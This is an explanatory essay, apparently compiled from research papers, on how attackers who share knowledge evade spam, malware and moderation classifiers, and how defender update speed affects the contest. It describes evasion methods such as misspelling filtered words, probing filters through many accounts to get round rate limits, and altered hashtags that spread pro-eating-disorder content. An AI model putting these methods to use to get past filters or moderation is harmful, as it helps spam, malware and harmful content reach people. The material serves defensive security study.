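# How attackers who share knowledge evade deployed classifiers, and how fast defenders can respond

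## What it means to evade a deployed classifier, and how evasion becomes shared

A deployed classifier is a system in live use that sorts inputs into allowed and blocked, or clean and suspect. Spam filters do this with email, antivirus engines with files, and plagiarism checkers and the safety filters around language models with text. Evasion means changing an input so that the classifier allows it and it still serves the sender's purpose. An attacker is anyone who tries this, whatever the motive, including a student who rewords a copied paragraph and a criminal who disguises a virus. The defender is the organisation that runs and updates the classifier.

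A deployed classifier usually has one defender and many attackers, who can share what they learn. Once one attacker finds a way to evade the classifier, the others can use it too. Meanwhile, the defender has to notice the evasion, develop a fix and deploy a new version.

### Scores, thresholds and false positives

Most classifiers compute a score for the input and compare it with a threshold. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes the score for malware (harmful software) as a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that a file is malicious. The detector flags the file if the score reaches the threshold.

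Suppose a toy spam filter gives 2 points for the word "cheap" and 3 points for "pills", and blocks any message x whose total score g(x) is at least 4. A message that offers cheap pills scores 5, so the filter blocks it. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes the textbook evasion, in which the spammer writes "che4p" instead. A human reader still understands the offer, but the filter has no points for that string, so the score falls to 3 and the message goes through.

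Lowering the threshold to 3 would catch the misspelt advertisement, but it would also catch a patient's message to a doctor about her pills, which scores 3 as well. A legitimate input that the classifier wrongly flags or blocks is a false positive. If a provider handles a million legitimate messages a day and its false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, it blocks another 4,000 of them daily. The gain from a lower threshold may also not last. Biggio and colleagues point out that a slightly stricter threshold defeats only an attacker whose score is just below the old one, so they assume a smarter attacker who pushes the score as low as possible. In the toy example, this spammer misspells "pills" too, the score drops to 0, and no usable threshold catches the message.

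Other kinds of stricter filtering can also block legitimate content. In February 2026 Microsoft updated a rule about web addresses in its Exchange Online mail service to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). According to Microsoft's closing notice on the incident, *EX1227432* (2026), the change may have caused the service to quarantine users' legitimate mail, and the incident lasted about seven and a half days. Windows Central's *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its criteria keep changing because spammers have become better at avoiding detection.

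Attackers are constrained because a disguised input still has to work. A spam message, for example, has to stay readable. Li and colleagues mention Android apps, which must list the permissions they use. If a malware author deletes a suspicious permission from the list, the app fails when it runs.

Evasion differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the defender's training data. It also differs from concept drift, a change over time in the data a classifier receives, which lowers accuracy even when no one is trying to evade the classifier. The vocabulary of legitimate mail changes, for example. Evasion and drift are hard to tell apart in practice because a falling detection rate looks much the same in both cases, so a falling rate alone is weak evidence of an arms race.

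### The reactive cycle and the proactive one

Biggio and his co-authors describe what usually happens as a reactive arms race, in which the attacker and the designer take turns. The attacker studies the classifier, for instance by finding out which words the filter blocks, and changes the input to get past it. The designer then collects the new samples and updates the classifier, either by retraining it on them or by adding features (new properties of the input for the classifier to measure). In the toy example, retraining adds "che4p" to the filter's dictionary with points of its own, and the spammer then tries another spelling.

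Biggio and colleagues' favourite real example of evasion is image spam. Around 2005 or 2006, spammers began to put their text inside attached images, where text-only filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures that identify images already known to be spam. Spammers then defeated both by adding random visual noise, and researchers answered with classifiers trained on the images' visual properties. The volume of image spam later fell, but Biggio and colleagues call the cause debatable. The countermeasures may have helped, but spammers also had a reason to drop images because they took longer to generate and more bandwidth to send.

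Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, tested ten full email security products and one open-source filter against live mail. They describe phishing messages that look like ordinary business or consumer mail and link to web pages where the harmful content appears only after redirects or browser checks, so an automatic scanner may miss it.

A purely reactive defender can respond to a new trick only after it has been used. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, therefore advocate a proactive cycle. Before deployment, the designer writes down what an attacker would want, know and be able to change, simulates the attacks that follow from those assumptions, measures the damage, adds countermeasures where needed and repeats the process on the new design. They expect this to delay each step of the arms race,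 because attackers need more time, skill and money to find the next weakness, but they do not promise that it will end the race.

That expectation seems reasonable, though it depends on how well the designer guesses. Biggio and colleagues concede that the method does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker, but they also note that in certain abstract models a suitably designed reactive learner can compete with a proactive one. The two cycles can also conflict. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) considers a classifier that accepts only inputs in a narrow range around the legitimate ones. It warns that an attacker who gets into that range has learned enough to look just like legitimate traffic, which leaves the defender little to retrain on. It proposes hiding from attackers, at the design stage, which features matter most,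 so that the defender still has useful information for retraining later.

### What attackers pass to one another, and how

Both cycles show a single adversary. An older legal paper is more useful for understanding what changes when there are many. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) asks when a hidden defence works, and starts with the example of a pit covered with leaves. The first trespasser may well fall in, but the second will not if he saw the fall or was told where the pit is, and someone can tell everyone by posting a note on an internet bulletin board. Swire argues that the answer depends on three factors: whether attackers can attack repeatedly, whether they learn anything from an attempt, and whether they can communicate what they learn. His everyday example is video games, where websites offering secret moves and "cheats" appear almost as soon as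 a game comes out.

Swire's paper, a draft built on analogy, covers firewalls, packaged software and encryption, and does not measure how quickly knowledge spreads. But its three factors apply fairly well to classifiers. An attempt often takes little effort, and the attacker can often see the verdict. When the verdict is hidden, as with a filter that silently discards mail, the classifier is more like Swire's hidden camera, from which an intruder learns little even after many visits.

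Attackers can share four rather different things.

**A finished evasive item** is a message or file that already gets past the classifier. The recipient needs no skill and can send it unchanged. It is also the easiest thing to stop, because a defender who obtains one copy can block every exact copy by its signature.

**A technique** is the idea behind the item, such as "misspell the words that the filter counts". It can produce any number of different items, so blocking one achieves little, but the recipient has to understand the idea and use it to make their own item.

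**A tool** applies the technique automatically. Schneier (2017) explains the difference with locks in *Class Breaks*. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock is a new job. But if someone finds a flaw in a hotel's electronic locks and publishes software that exploits it, anyone can use it to open every door. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives the example of phishing kits, which break into vulnerable legitimate websites and hide phishing pages there. People who lack the skill to do this by hand can run the kits. However, a defender who gets hold of a tool can use it to generate as many training samples as retraining requires.

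**Test access** is the ability to try inputs on the classifier, or on a copy of it, and see the verdict before the real attempt. An attacker can use it to find an evasion by changing an input until it passes, or by using the verdicts as labels to train a substitute classifier and practising on that. Some prior knowledge still helps. Biggio and Roli note that adding code that never runs will not affect a malware detector that watches how a program behaves, so an attacker must at least know what kind of evidence the detector uses, which another attacker can tell them.

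These things spread through several channels. Forums let attackers trade advice and earn a reputation for it. Services sell tools or tests to people who would rather not build their own, and Biggio and Roli attribute much of the growth in attacks to an underground economy that makes attacks easy to profit from. Public posts reach everyone at once, including the defender. Attackers can also imitate each other without communicating. For example, a spammer who finds a rival's message in his own inbox learns that it got past the filter.

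Some evidence on the effect of public posts comes from research on software flaws. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full public disclosure of flaws left the total volume of attacks unchanged but made them come earlier in a flaw's life. If the same holds for classifiers, a public post would mainly make attacks come earlier, which would still matter a good deal to a defender trying to retrain quickly.

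### Discovery time, spread time and update time

Three lengths of time describe the race between attackers and defenders. Discovery time is how long it takes for some attacker to find a working evasion. Spread time is how long that evasion takes to reach the other attackers. Update time is how long the defender takes to deploy a fix after the evasion is first used, including noticing it, labelling samples, retraining and releasing the new version. If the finder uses the evasion at once, spread time and update time start together.

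In an invented example, a new version of a filter goes live on day 0, and a spammer finds and uses a way past it on day 20. If the spread time is 3 days and the update time is 10, the other spammers learn the trick on day 23 and can use it for seven days, until the fix arrives on day 30. If the spread time were 12 days, they would learn it on day 32, two days after it stopped working.

The number of attackers matters in two ways. The first is that a larger group finds a working evasion sooner. Suppose fifty attackers search independently, each would need 100 days on average, and time already spent searching does not improve anyone's chances. The first success then comes after two days on average (100 divided by 50). If that attacker shares the method, the average attacker waits two days plus the time the method takes to reach him, instead of 100 days.

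The second is the damage while the evasion works. If n other attackers all receive it after spread time s, and the update time u is longer than s, the total use they and the finder get from it is

u + n(u − s)

attacker-days. With 100 others and the figures above, that is 10 + 100 × 7 = 710, against 10 if the finder had kept quiet. Cutting the update time by three days brings the total down to 407, and slowing the spread by three days brings it down to 410. The model is crude, since real attackers do not all get the news on the same day, but it does suggest that a defender facing a crowd should care about both.

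The closest precedent for this timeline is the "window of exposure" for software flaws, which Schneier (2000) drew in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*. It has five phases: nobody has discovered the flaw; a few people know of it; someone announces it; someone publishes an automatic attack tool; the vendor issues a patch. Discovery time corresponds to the first phase, spread time to the next three, and update time ends with the patch. Schneier wanted to reduce the area under the curve, which the formula above calculates.

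A software patch works only where somebody installs it. Schneier cites credit card thefts in early 2000 through a flaw for which a patch had existed for a year and a half. By contrast, a mail provider that runs its own filter can update it for all its users at once. But a retrained classifier may still miss the next variation on the same trick, whereas a patch fixes a particular flaw. The point from which to measure a defender's response time is also hard to date, because a successful evasion sets off no alarm.

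Whether sharing lets attackers outpace a single defender depends on the relative speed of the two sides and on how much attackers can learn from their peers. Sharing can also inform the defender. *Tangled in the Threads* (2000), a column on Schneier's ideas, describes how one clever person's discovery passes to many unskilled users, and adds that the same factors also help defenders. In Swire's example, the owner of the pit likewise learns from trespassers how to build a better one. A trick that thousands of people use produces thousands of samples, and a defender can read a public forum as easily as an attacker can. Schneier thought that publicity and even attack tools could hasten patches, but he also knew of many vendors who ignored the problem, so what a defender learns from sharing helps only if it leads to faster updates.

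## How attackers learn a hidden classifier from one another

Attackers rarely see the rule inside a classifier. A spammer does not know which words the filter counts or how many points each one carries, and banks keep their credit scoring formulas secret. But people see how others' attempts turned out. A group that compares enough results can work out a good part of the rule before any member has found an evasion that works.

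Most of the theory comes from strategic classification, a field that studies people who spend effort or money changing their features to get a better result from a classifier. Papers in this field usually assume that everyone knows the classifier's rule exactly, which makes the mathematics easier but is true of few real systems.

### Learning from other people's scores

*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) drops that assumption. The paper is about applicants for loans and college places, who learn from friends and acquaintances how earlier applications went. Applying it to spammers or malware authors is an extension, but the mathematics relevant here does not depend on anyone's motive.

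In the model, a decision-maker scores people with a linear rule. The score is w·x, the sum of a person's features x after each is multiplied by its weight in w. Only the decision-maker sees w. The first members of a group apply with their features unchanged, then share their features and scores with the rest of the group. The others fit a linear rule to this data by least squares, choosing the weights that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and reported scores.

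The data may leave some weights undetermined. If nobody in the group has ever owned a home, for example, any weight on home ownership fits the group's results equally well. Bechavod and colleagues assume that people are cautious and pick the smallest weights that fit, so they give home ownership a weight of zero and put no effort into it. The group's estimate is then exactly Πw, where Π is the projection onto the directions that its members' features cover, so the estimate matches the true rule in those directions and is zero in the rest.

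Each person then decides how far to change. A change Δ has an estimated benefit of Πw·Δ and a cost of ½ΔᵀAΔ, where the matrix A describes how expensive the features are to change. Since the cost grows with the square of the change, each further step costs more than the one before, and the person stops where the extra cost, AΔ, equals the extra estimated benefit, Πw. This gives

Δ = A⁻¹Πw.

Suppose the rule is w = (3, 2, 1) and every feature is equally hard to change, so that A is the identity matrix and drops out. One group's data vary only in feature 1, with zeros elsewhere. It estimates the rule as (3, 0, 0), so its members raise feature 1 by 3, which raises their real scores by 3 × 3 = 9. Another group's data vary only in feature 2, so it estimates (0, 2, 0) and its members gain 2 × 2 = 4. If the two groups pool their results, everyone can estimate (3, 2, 0) and gain 13. That is enough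 for a person 10 points short of the threshold to pass, which neither group's estimate would allow alone.

Pooling helps here because the groups know different things. If both groups' data varied only in feature 1, they would still gain 9 after pooling. Bechavod and colleagues define a measure of how much two groups' information overlaps, and prove that it limits how unequal the groups' improvements can be. The model suggests that attackers on a forum learn more from the same number of attempts if they try many different things than if they all send much the same message.

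A group's gain also depends on which features it knows about. If feature 1 were four times as hard to change, the first group would raise it by only 0.75 and gain 2.25 points, less than the second group's 4, even though feature 1 has the larger weight. Partial knowledge can even lower a group's score when changing one feature also changes another, because the group may lose more on the feature it knows nothing about than it gains on the one it understands. Similarly, Bechavod and colleagues prove that applicants' true quality, such as their ability to repay a loan, can get worse in some groups even when the decision-maker has chosen the rule to make people better off on average.

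The model favors attackers by assuming that the rule is linear and fixed and that peers report their results truthfully. Most importantly, it assumes that peers see their exact scores, which users of a spam filter or virus scanner often do not.

### When attackers see only pass or fail

Each exact score gives the group an equation about the weights. With three features, scores from three sufficiently different peers are enough to determine the whole rule. A verdict shows only which side of the threshold an input fell on, so a message that passed by 1 point looks the same as one that passed by 50. The most informative results are pairs of nearly identical inputs with different verdicts. Ordinary attempts seldom produce such pairs, so an attacker who wants them usually has to run tests.

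Hiding the scores is not a sufficient defence. In *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark*, Dang, Huang and Chang (2017) report laboratory tests on two detectors of malicious PDF files, in which they achieved evasion for every file in their sample using only accept-or-reject verdicts from the detectors.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied how many tests an attacker needs to evade a linear classifier. Their attacker wants to get a message past the classifier with as few changes as possible, because each word he adds or disguises makes the message a little worse. He cares about the classifier's rule only insofar as it helps him do this.

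Lowd and Meek prove that when features can take any numerical value, an attacker can get as close as he likes to the passing input that suits him best, using a number of tests that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. When features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word occurs in a message, finding out whether a given word can affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in all cases. But if all changes are equally undesirable to the attacker, he can still efficiently find a passing message that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes, even though he only partly understands the filter.

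Lowd and Meek then tried this on spam. They trained two common types of linear filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The simulated attacker started with one spam message and one legitimate one, and could change only words on a given list. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list. The median numbers of tests were as follows.

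| Words the attacker could change | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | 261,000 | 119,000 |
| The 1,000 most common words | 25,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | 23,000 | 9,000 |

The attacker changed few words per message, with a median between 10 and 34, and more than half of the messages were within 17% of the fewest changes possible. The number of tests varied widely, though, and the longest run took about 6.5 million.

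The shorter lists cut the number of tests by about nine-tenths and raised the number of changed words only moderately, from 23 to between 31 and 34 for naive Bayes and from 10 to 12 for maximum entropy. The random list did as well as the list of common words, so the saving of a couple of hundred thousand tests came from searching fewer words and had little to do with choosing them well. A list of words that another attacker had already found to work should save many more tests, although Lowd and Meek did not test this.

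These figures are rough guides to what a real spammer would need. They leave out the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict (16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy). On the other hand, Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse, and say that someone who knows the subject could manage with far fewer tests. They also set the filters to block 10% of the legitimate mail in their test set. Few providers would accept that many false positives, and a more lenient filter should be easier to evade.

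The filters also stayed the same throughout each attack. Lowd and Meek leave open whether knowing the current filter would still help attackers after defenders retrain it, which is a question about how fast defenders update it.

### Spreading the tests over many accounts

Several thousand tests is a lot for one person with one email account. A provider can make testing even harder by limiting how many messages an account may send, or by closing accounts that keep sending spam to themselves. Dang and colleagues assume that a mail provider would do this, and they treat tests as the resource the attacker most needs to conserve.

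A limit on each account works much less well against a group. Suppose a provider allows 100 test messages per account per day. A single account would need 90 days to run 9,000 tests, the lowest median in the table. Ninety accounts could split those tests and finish in one day, whether they belong to ninety people or to one. For 261,000 tests, the same ninety accounts would need 29 days. The limit therefore protects the filter only to the extent that more accounts are hard to get.

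Sharing results also saves tests. Ninety spammers who each ran their own search would need 810,000 tests in total. If they pool their results, they can learn about the filter once, and each then needs only enough tests to adapt the finding to his own message. Services that sell test access do something similar for customers who never meet.

Dividing by ninety overstates the gain somewhat. In Lowd and Meek's search, the choice of each test depends on earlier verdicts, so the members have to share results as they go and cannot run all the tests at once. They also have to trust each other, because a member who reports a blocked message as delivered, by mistake or on purpose, can mislead the others.

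The defender's one advantage here is that all the tests arrive in one place. Each account may send only a few messages, but the provider can compare messages across accounts and look for long runs of near-copies that differ by a word or two. The more thinly the attackers spread their tests, the less the defender can see in any single account and the more it depends on linking accounts to each other. Legitimate senders also produce runs of near-copies, since an invoice or a newsletter goes out thousands of times with small differences, so a detector of suspicious testing has false positives too.

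### Copying without working out the rule

Attackers can also copy whatever seems to get through, without inferring how the classifier works. In a well-documented case, Instagram users posted material that encouraged eating disorders, and the company blocked searches for some of their hashtags and attached warnings to others. Many of the people who then got around these measures were probably ill themselves, and calling them attackers is not a judgment of their character.

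Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Thyghgapp*, collected 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and looked for altered spellings of the moderated tags. They found that the community had adopted these variants to get around the restrictions, and that the variants became more complex over time. Groups that used the variants showed 15% to 30% more participation and support than groups around the original tags. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, followed up by studying over two million posts, and found that altered spellings became more frequent and moved further from the original words.

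Users did not need to understand Instagram's moderation to evade it. Anyone who saw an altered tag on a visible post could reuse it without knowing which tags the company had restricted. Using the tag also spread it, because people use hashtags to find each other. A misspelling that nobody else used would have escaped the block but reached no one, so users had a strong reason to copy each other. This also made the variants easy for moderators to see.

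The two studies are good evidence that evasive spellings spread through a community, but weaker evidence that evasion explains all of that spread. Stewart and colleagues note that distinctive spelling also builds solidarity and sets a group apart from outsiders. They found that newcomers drove the change, perhaps because new members wanted to make a mark or because banned users had returned under new names. Participation was higher around the variants, but this may be because the most committed users were the most likely to adopt them. Post counts also cannot show who copied whom, or how long a variant lasted before Instagram restricted it. The defence was a list of tags, and copying may work less well against a classifier that uses many features.

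Two recent models cover that harder case. In *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (Xie, Zuo and colleagues, 2024), unqualified people either work to become qualified or imitate the whole profile of someone who already is, like a student who hires an impostor to sit an exam. Xie and colleagues expect people to copy whole profiles because decision-makers tend to stop using features that are easy to change one at a time. Imitators do not know in advance what score they will get, and the decision-maker catches each one with probability ε. Honest effort succeeds with probability q.

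Their main result about behaviour is that the effect of raising the acceptance threshold depends on q + ε. If the sum is at least 1, raising the threshold always makes cheating more common relative to honest effort. If it is below 1, cheating first becomes more common as the threshold rises and then less common. With q = 0.5 and ε = 0.3, for example, cheating peaks at an intermediate threshold, so a defender who starts below it and becomes slightly stricter will get more cheating. Better detection moves the peak to a higher threshold. The result applies only in part to attackers, because everyone in the model can choose to become qualified, and malware authors have no comparable honest option.

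Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, connect imitation with fairness. A common definition of individual fairness requires a classifier to assign the same verdict to any two people whose features lie within a distance δ of each other. Anyone who can see an accepted person, and can get within δ of that person's features, will therefore be accepted too. What people can achieve then depends on which accepted peers they see, and one visible success makes others possible nearby. Lv and colleagues train their classifier on simulated imitation, randomly varying who sees whom, and report that it treats similar people more consistently in experiments on synthetic and real data.

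Their examples are exams, credit and hiring, but spam filters face the same difficulty. People would find it strange if a filter delivered one message and blocked an almost identical one, yet a filter that treats similar messages alike is easy to evade by imitating legitimate ones. The spammer's imitation must still sell something, though, which may put it further than δ from any legitimate message.

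### When secrecy helps the defender

The invented example from earlier shows roughly how much secrecy helps the defender. With w = (3, 2, 1) and equal costs, a person who knew the whole rule would gain 9 + 4 + 1 = 14 points. Hiding the rule reduces that gain by 10 points for the second group and 5 for the first, but by only 1 for the pooled groups, because nobody has data on feature 3. Secrecy works best against people who have few others to ask, who may not be the people the defender most wants to stop.

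Secrecy can even increase the defender's errors. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work by Ghalme and colleagues, who studied people who see only past cases and the classifier's decisions on them. They defined the price of opacity as the classifier's error when the rule is hidden minus its error when the rule is public, and showed that this price can be positive. For example, a lender who expects applicants to polish their applications might set a high standard to compensate. Qualified applicants who do not know what the lender's standard is may improve the wrong parts of their applications and fall short, so the lender rejects people it wanted to accept.

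Cohen and colleagues add an intermediate option, in which the decision-maker truthfully narrows down the possible rules without naming the one in use. The payoffs in one of their examples show why this can beat full disclosure. Two-thirds of applicants are qualified, acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and an unqualified applicant can make himself look qualified at a cost of 0.75. If the lender publishes its rule, every unqualified applicant gains by disguising himself, so the lender accepts everyone and is wrong about a third of them. Suppose instead that the lender keeps the same rule but tells applicants only that it uses either this rule or one that rejects everyone, and that applicants think the two equally likely (an assumption for illustration). The disguise then has an expected value of 0.5, which is less than its cost, so nobody uses it and the lender judges everyone correctly.

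Complete secrecy would give the same result in such a simple case, but partial disclosure works better when qualified people also need to prepare. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a technology company that tells candidates its interview will cover lists and binary trees. A competent programmer can review these topics and pass, while someone who cannot program benefits less from the hint. Mail providers do something similar when they publish guidelines that help legitimate newsletter senders stay out of the spam folder without revealing the filter's weights.

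Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, consider a decision-maker who keeps changing the rule and hides the current version. People know the past versions and respond to a weighted average of them. The most recent of these has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1 and a larger γ means a longer memory. Hiding each rule instead of publishing it in advance can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 10 for γ = 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is k, the largest number of different starting points that people can disguise as the same input.

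This is partly because people who know the rule and cannot pass gain nothing by changing their features, so the decision-maker sees their original features. People guessing from old rules change theirs anyway, and the decision-maker then has to learn from inputs that no longer show the original features. The larger k is, the more starting points each input could have come from.

This does not show that spam filters should be public. The multipliers describe worst cases for decision-makers who do not randomise. The model assumes that some fixed rule would judge everyone correctly even after they had responded to it, which no known spam filter does. It also assumes that people know every past rule in full, as college applicants may know last year's cut-off score, whereas spammers have to reconstruct old filters from their verdicts.

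The case for disclosing a classifier's rule depends mostly on who is adapting to it. Lenders and colleges lose something when qualified applicants fail, and much of the benefit of disclosure in these papers comes from helping those applicants pass. Some legitimate programmers want to avoid false positives from a virus scanner, but the people who study the scanner most closely are likely to be malware authors, and publishing its rule would help them more. It therefore seems sensible for the scanner's developers to keep the weights secret and give legitimate users general guidance, though secrecy probably won't help much once attackers can test freely and compare results.

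Hiding the verdicts as well would hinder attackers more, but it can also harm honest users. If a filter silently discards mail, a patient may never find out that her message to her doctor was lost, while a spammer who has an account with the same provider can still check whether his test message arrived.

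## Whether the side that updates faster wins

Even if attackers eventually work out a hidden rule by comparing results, the defender can change the rule before they have made much use of what they learned. How quickly the defender must act depends on how fast findings spread among the attackers and whether they plan for the next update.

### A model of repeated updates

The following model extends the earlier timeline to repeated updates, using assumed numbers for illustration. Each of N attackers finds an evasion at rate λ per day, so the group waits 1/(Nλ) days on average for its first success. The attacker who finds the evasion uses it immediately. It takes s days to spread to the other attackers, and the defenders take D days to update the classifier. We assume that every update blocks the evasion and that the attackers then have to start their search over.

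One cycle lasts 1/(Nλ) + D days on average. A typical attacker, who heard of the evasion from somebody else, can use it for D − s of those days. The share of time during which he holds a working evasion is therefore

max(0, D − s) / (1/(Nλ) + D).

If an attacker working alone needs 60 days on average to find an evasion, a group of 100 finds one every 0.6 days, and the formula gives the following shares.

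| Attackers | Spread time | Update time | Share of time with a working evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 day | 7 days | 79% |
| 100 | 1 day | 2 days | 38% |
| 100 | 1 day | 1 day | 0% |
| 100 | 3 days | 7 days | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1 day | 7 days | 85% |

Increasing the group from 100 attackers to 1,000 raises the share of time they have a working evasion by only six percentage points, because 100 attackers already find evasions quickly. Making evasions harder to find helps the defender more, but only if the increase in difficulty is large. If each attacker needed 600 days to find one instead of 60, the share against a defender who updates weekly would fall from 79% to 46%. Cutting the update time to two days would by itself lower the share more than that. The share reaches zero for attackers other than the finder only when the defender updates as fast as news of an evasion spreads. The finder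 can still use each evasion for one day, but averaged over all 100 attackers, that is only 0.6% of the time.

A defender that updates faster deploys more fixes, and each fix may introduce new false positives. With a seven-day update time it deploys about 48 fixes a year, and with a one-day update time about 228.

Sharing also shortens the life of a trick. An attacker who keeps his discoveries to himself has to search for 60 days each time, so if each trick lasts seven days, he has a working evasion 10% of the time. The defender may take much longer to notice a trick that only one person uses. If it lasts 30 days, the attacker has a working evasion 33% of the time, still far below the 79% he gets by sharing against a defender who updates weekly. But if the defender fixes shared tricks in less than about 1.8 days, the attacker does better by not sharing. A fast defender might therefore persuade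 the most skilled attackers to stop sharing, though attackers who cannot find evasions themselves would still want to buy or copy them.

The result depends heavily on several assumptions. The most doubtful may be that attackers stop searching while they have an evasion that works. If they keep searching, 100 attackers find about 1.7 evasions a day and can hold the spares in reserve. A defender who fixed one a day would never exhaust that supply unless each fix also stopped some of the evasions in reserve, as retraining often does when evasions resemble each other. If attackers share the next evasion before the current one fails, the time it takes to spread no longer protects the defender either.

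The model also treats the update time as fixed, whereas a defender will probably notice a trick sooner if more people use it. Its attackers only look for weaknesses in the current filter and don't consider how the filter will react to what they do.

### When attackers plan for the next update

In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, moves first, and the other, the follower, sees the move and responds. Research on strategic classification usually assumes that the defender leads by deploying a classifier and that the people it classifies adapt at once. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that which side leads depends on how often each side updates.

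They call a defender proactive if it updates less often than the attackers and reactive if it updates more often. The words here refer only to speed, whereas in Biggio and colleagues' two cycles they refer to whether the defender plans ahead.

Their running example is a spam filter. If the filter stays the same for many months, spammers do best by writing whatever gets past it now. Suppose instead that the provider retrains it every couple of hours, while the spammers change their messages once a week. The current filter will be replaced soon after they start sending, so the clicks they get over the week depend on how the filter changes in response to the new messages. A sensible spammer therefore chooses messages that will still get acceptable results after the filter adapts to them.

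In symbols, θ is the classifier and μ summarizes the attackers' behaviour, such as the length of their messages and the kinds of words in them. The defender's loss is L(μ, θ) and the attackers' loss is R(μ, θ). Write μ*(θ) for the attackers' best response to a classifier and θ*(μ) for the defender's best response to a behaviour. There are two possible Stackelberg equilibria:

- If the defender leads, it picks the θ that minimizes L(μ*(θ), θ).
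- If the attackers lead, they pick the μ that minimizes R(μ, θ*(μ)).

The first theorem is that the slower side becomes the leader. The fast side has time to find its best response between any two moves of the slow side. The slow side learns to expect this and chooses the move that gives it the best result once the fast side has responded. A slow defender therefore ends up at the first equilibrium, and a fast defender ends up at the second.

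Zrnic and colleagues also prove that if the attackers have time to settle within each period, the slow defender's total loss over T periods exceeds the equilibrium loss by at most a constant times √d·T^(3/4), where d is the number of classifier parameters. The bound on the average excess per period shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many periods. For the fast defender, they prove only that both sides' average losses approach those of the second equilibrium in the limit.

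The second theorem covers a defender who trains a logistic regression (a common linear classifier) against attackers who can shift their features by a limited amount. Neither side does worse when the attackers lead than when the defender leads, and sometimes both do strictly better. Zrnic and colleagues prove the same for linear regression, where the algebra is short enough to follow.

Suppose a person's true score equals one feature plus noise, and everyone can inflate this feature by up to 2. The defender predicts the score by giving the feature a weight θ. If people inflate it by μ, the best weight is 1/(1 + μ²), since more inflation makes the feature less reliable. People gain μθ from the inflation.

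Against a slow defender, attackers treat the weight as given and inflate the feature by the full 2. The defender expects this and sets the weight at 1/5, so they gain 2 × 1/5 = 0.4. Against a fast defender, the weight depends on how much they inflate, and inflating by μ gains them μ/(1 + μ²), which peaks at 0.5 when μ = 1. They inflate half as much and gain more because the defender has less reason to distrust the feature. The defender's own loss, apart from the unavoidable noise, also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25. The example is somewhat artificial, because a defender could subtract an inflation that is the same for everyone by adding a constant to its prediction. The logistic case avoids this problem because only people in the negative class, such as spammers, can change their features.

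In this example, the faster defender makes smaller errors, but the people gaming it also do better than against a slower one. Its speed changes who moves first but does not stop the manipulation. Following could never hurt the defender if one side's loss always equaled the other's gain, but in other games either side may prefer to lead. Zrnic and colleagues establish the preference for following only in the two settings above.

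They checked the theory on 100 simulated data points. When people could shift a feature by up to 2 and half or nine-tenths of the population belonged to the negative class, both sides did clearly better with the attackers leading. When only a tenth belonged to that class, or the limit was 1, the two equilibria coincided. A second set of simulations replaced the limit with a cost of manipulation. The defender again did better as the follower, except when the cost was high and few people had a reason to manipulate, in which case the order made no difference.

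Each simulation ran for 50,000 periods, and the faster side updated 100 or 200 times per period. If the slower side were spammers who change their messages weekly, each simulation would cover about 960 years, with the provider retraining at least every couple of hours. The simulations are therefore evidence of where the process ends up, but little evidence of whether a real contest would get there.

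### A crowd may not show restraint

Zrnic and colleagues treat all the attackers as a single player. This player learns without regret, which means its average loss approaches that of the best fixed behaviour it could have chosen. No attacker has to find an evasion and tell the others, so the model leaves out the time an evasion takes to spread and cannot be used to study how attackers share knowledge.

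The result also depends on the attackers acting as a single player. In the regression example, speed helps the defender only if the attackers can restrain themselves as a group. The fast defender does better there because people inflate the feature by only 1. If a hundred people each decide alone, anyone who inflates by 2, the limit, keeps all of the extra gain, while the weight falls only slightly and the drop is shared by everybody. Each person therefore has a reason to inflate by 2. If they all do, the weight drops to 1/5 and both sides are back at 0.4, as with the slow defender.

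Groups sometimes coordinate to influence an algorithm. Zrnic and colleagues cite a study by Möhlmann and Zalmanson, who observed ride-hailing drivers switching off their apps together to make the pricing algorithm register a shortage, then coming back once fares had risen. Spammers on a forum could similarly agree to use a good trick sparingly. But anyone who read the forum could break the agreement, and it would be harder to enforce as more people learned the trick.

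To choose whether to lead or follow, the defender must also know how often the attackers adapt. Zrnic and colleagues think that large companies can estimate this from their monitoring of changes in the data, though such monitoring also picks up concept drift. They add that attackers might choose their own pace. If both sides preferred to lead, each might wait for the other, and in the extreme case they might never interact.

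### Reasons to update more slowly

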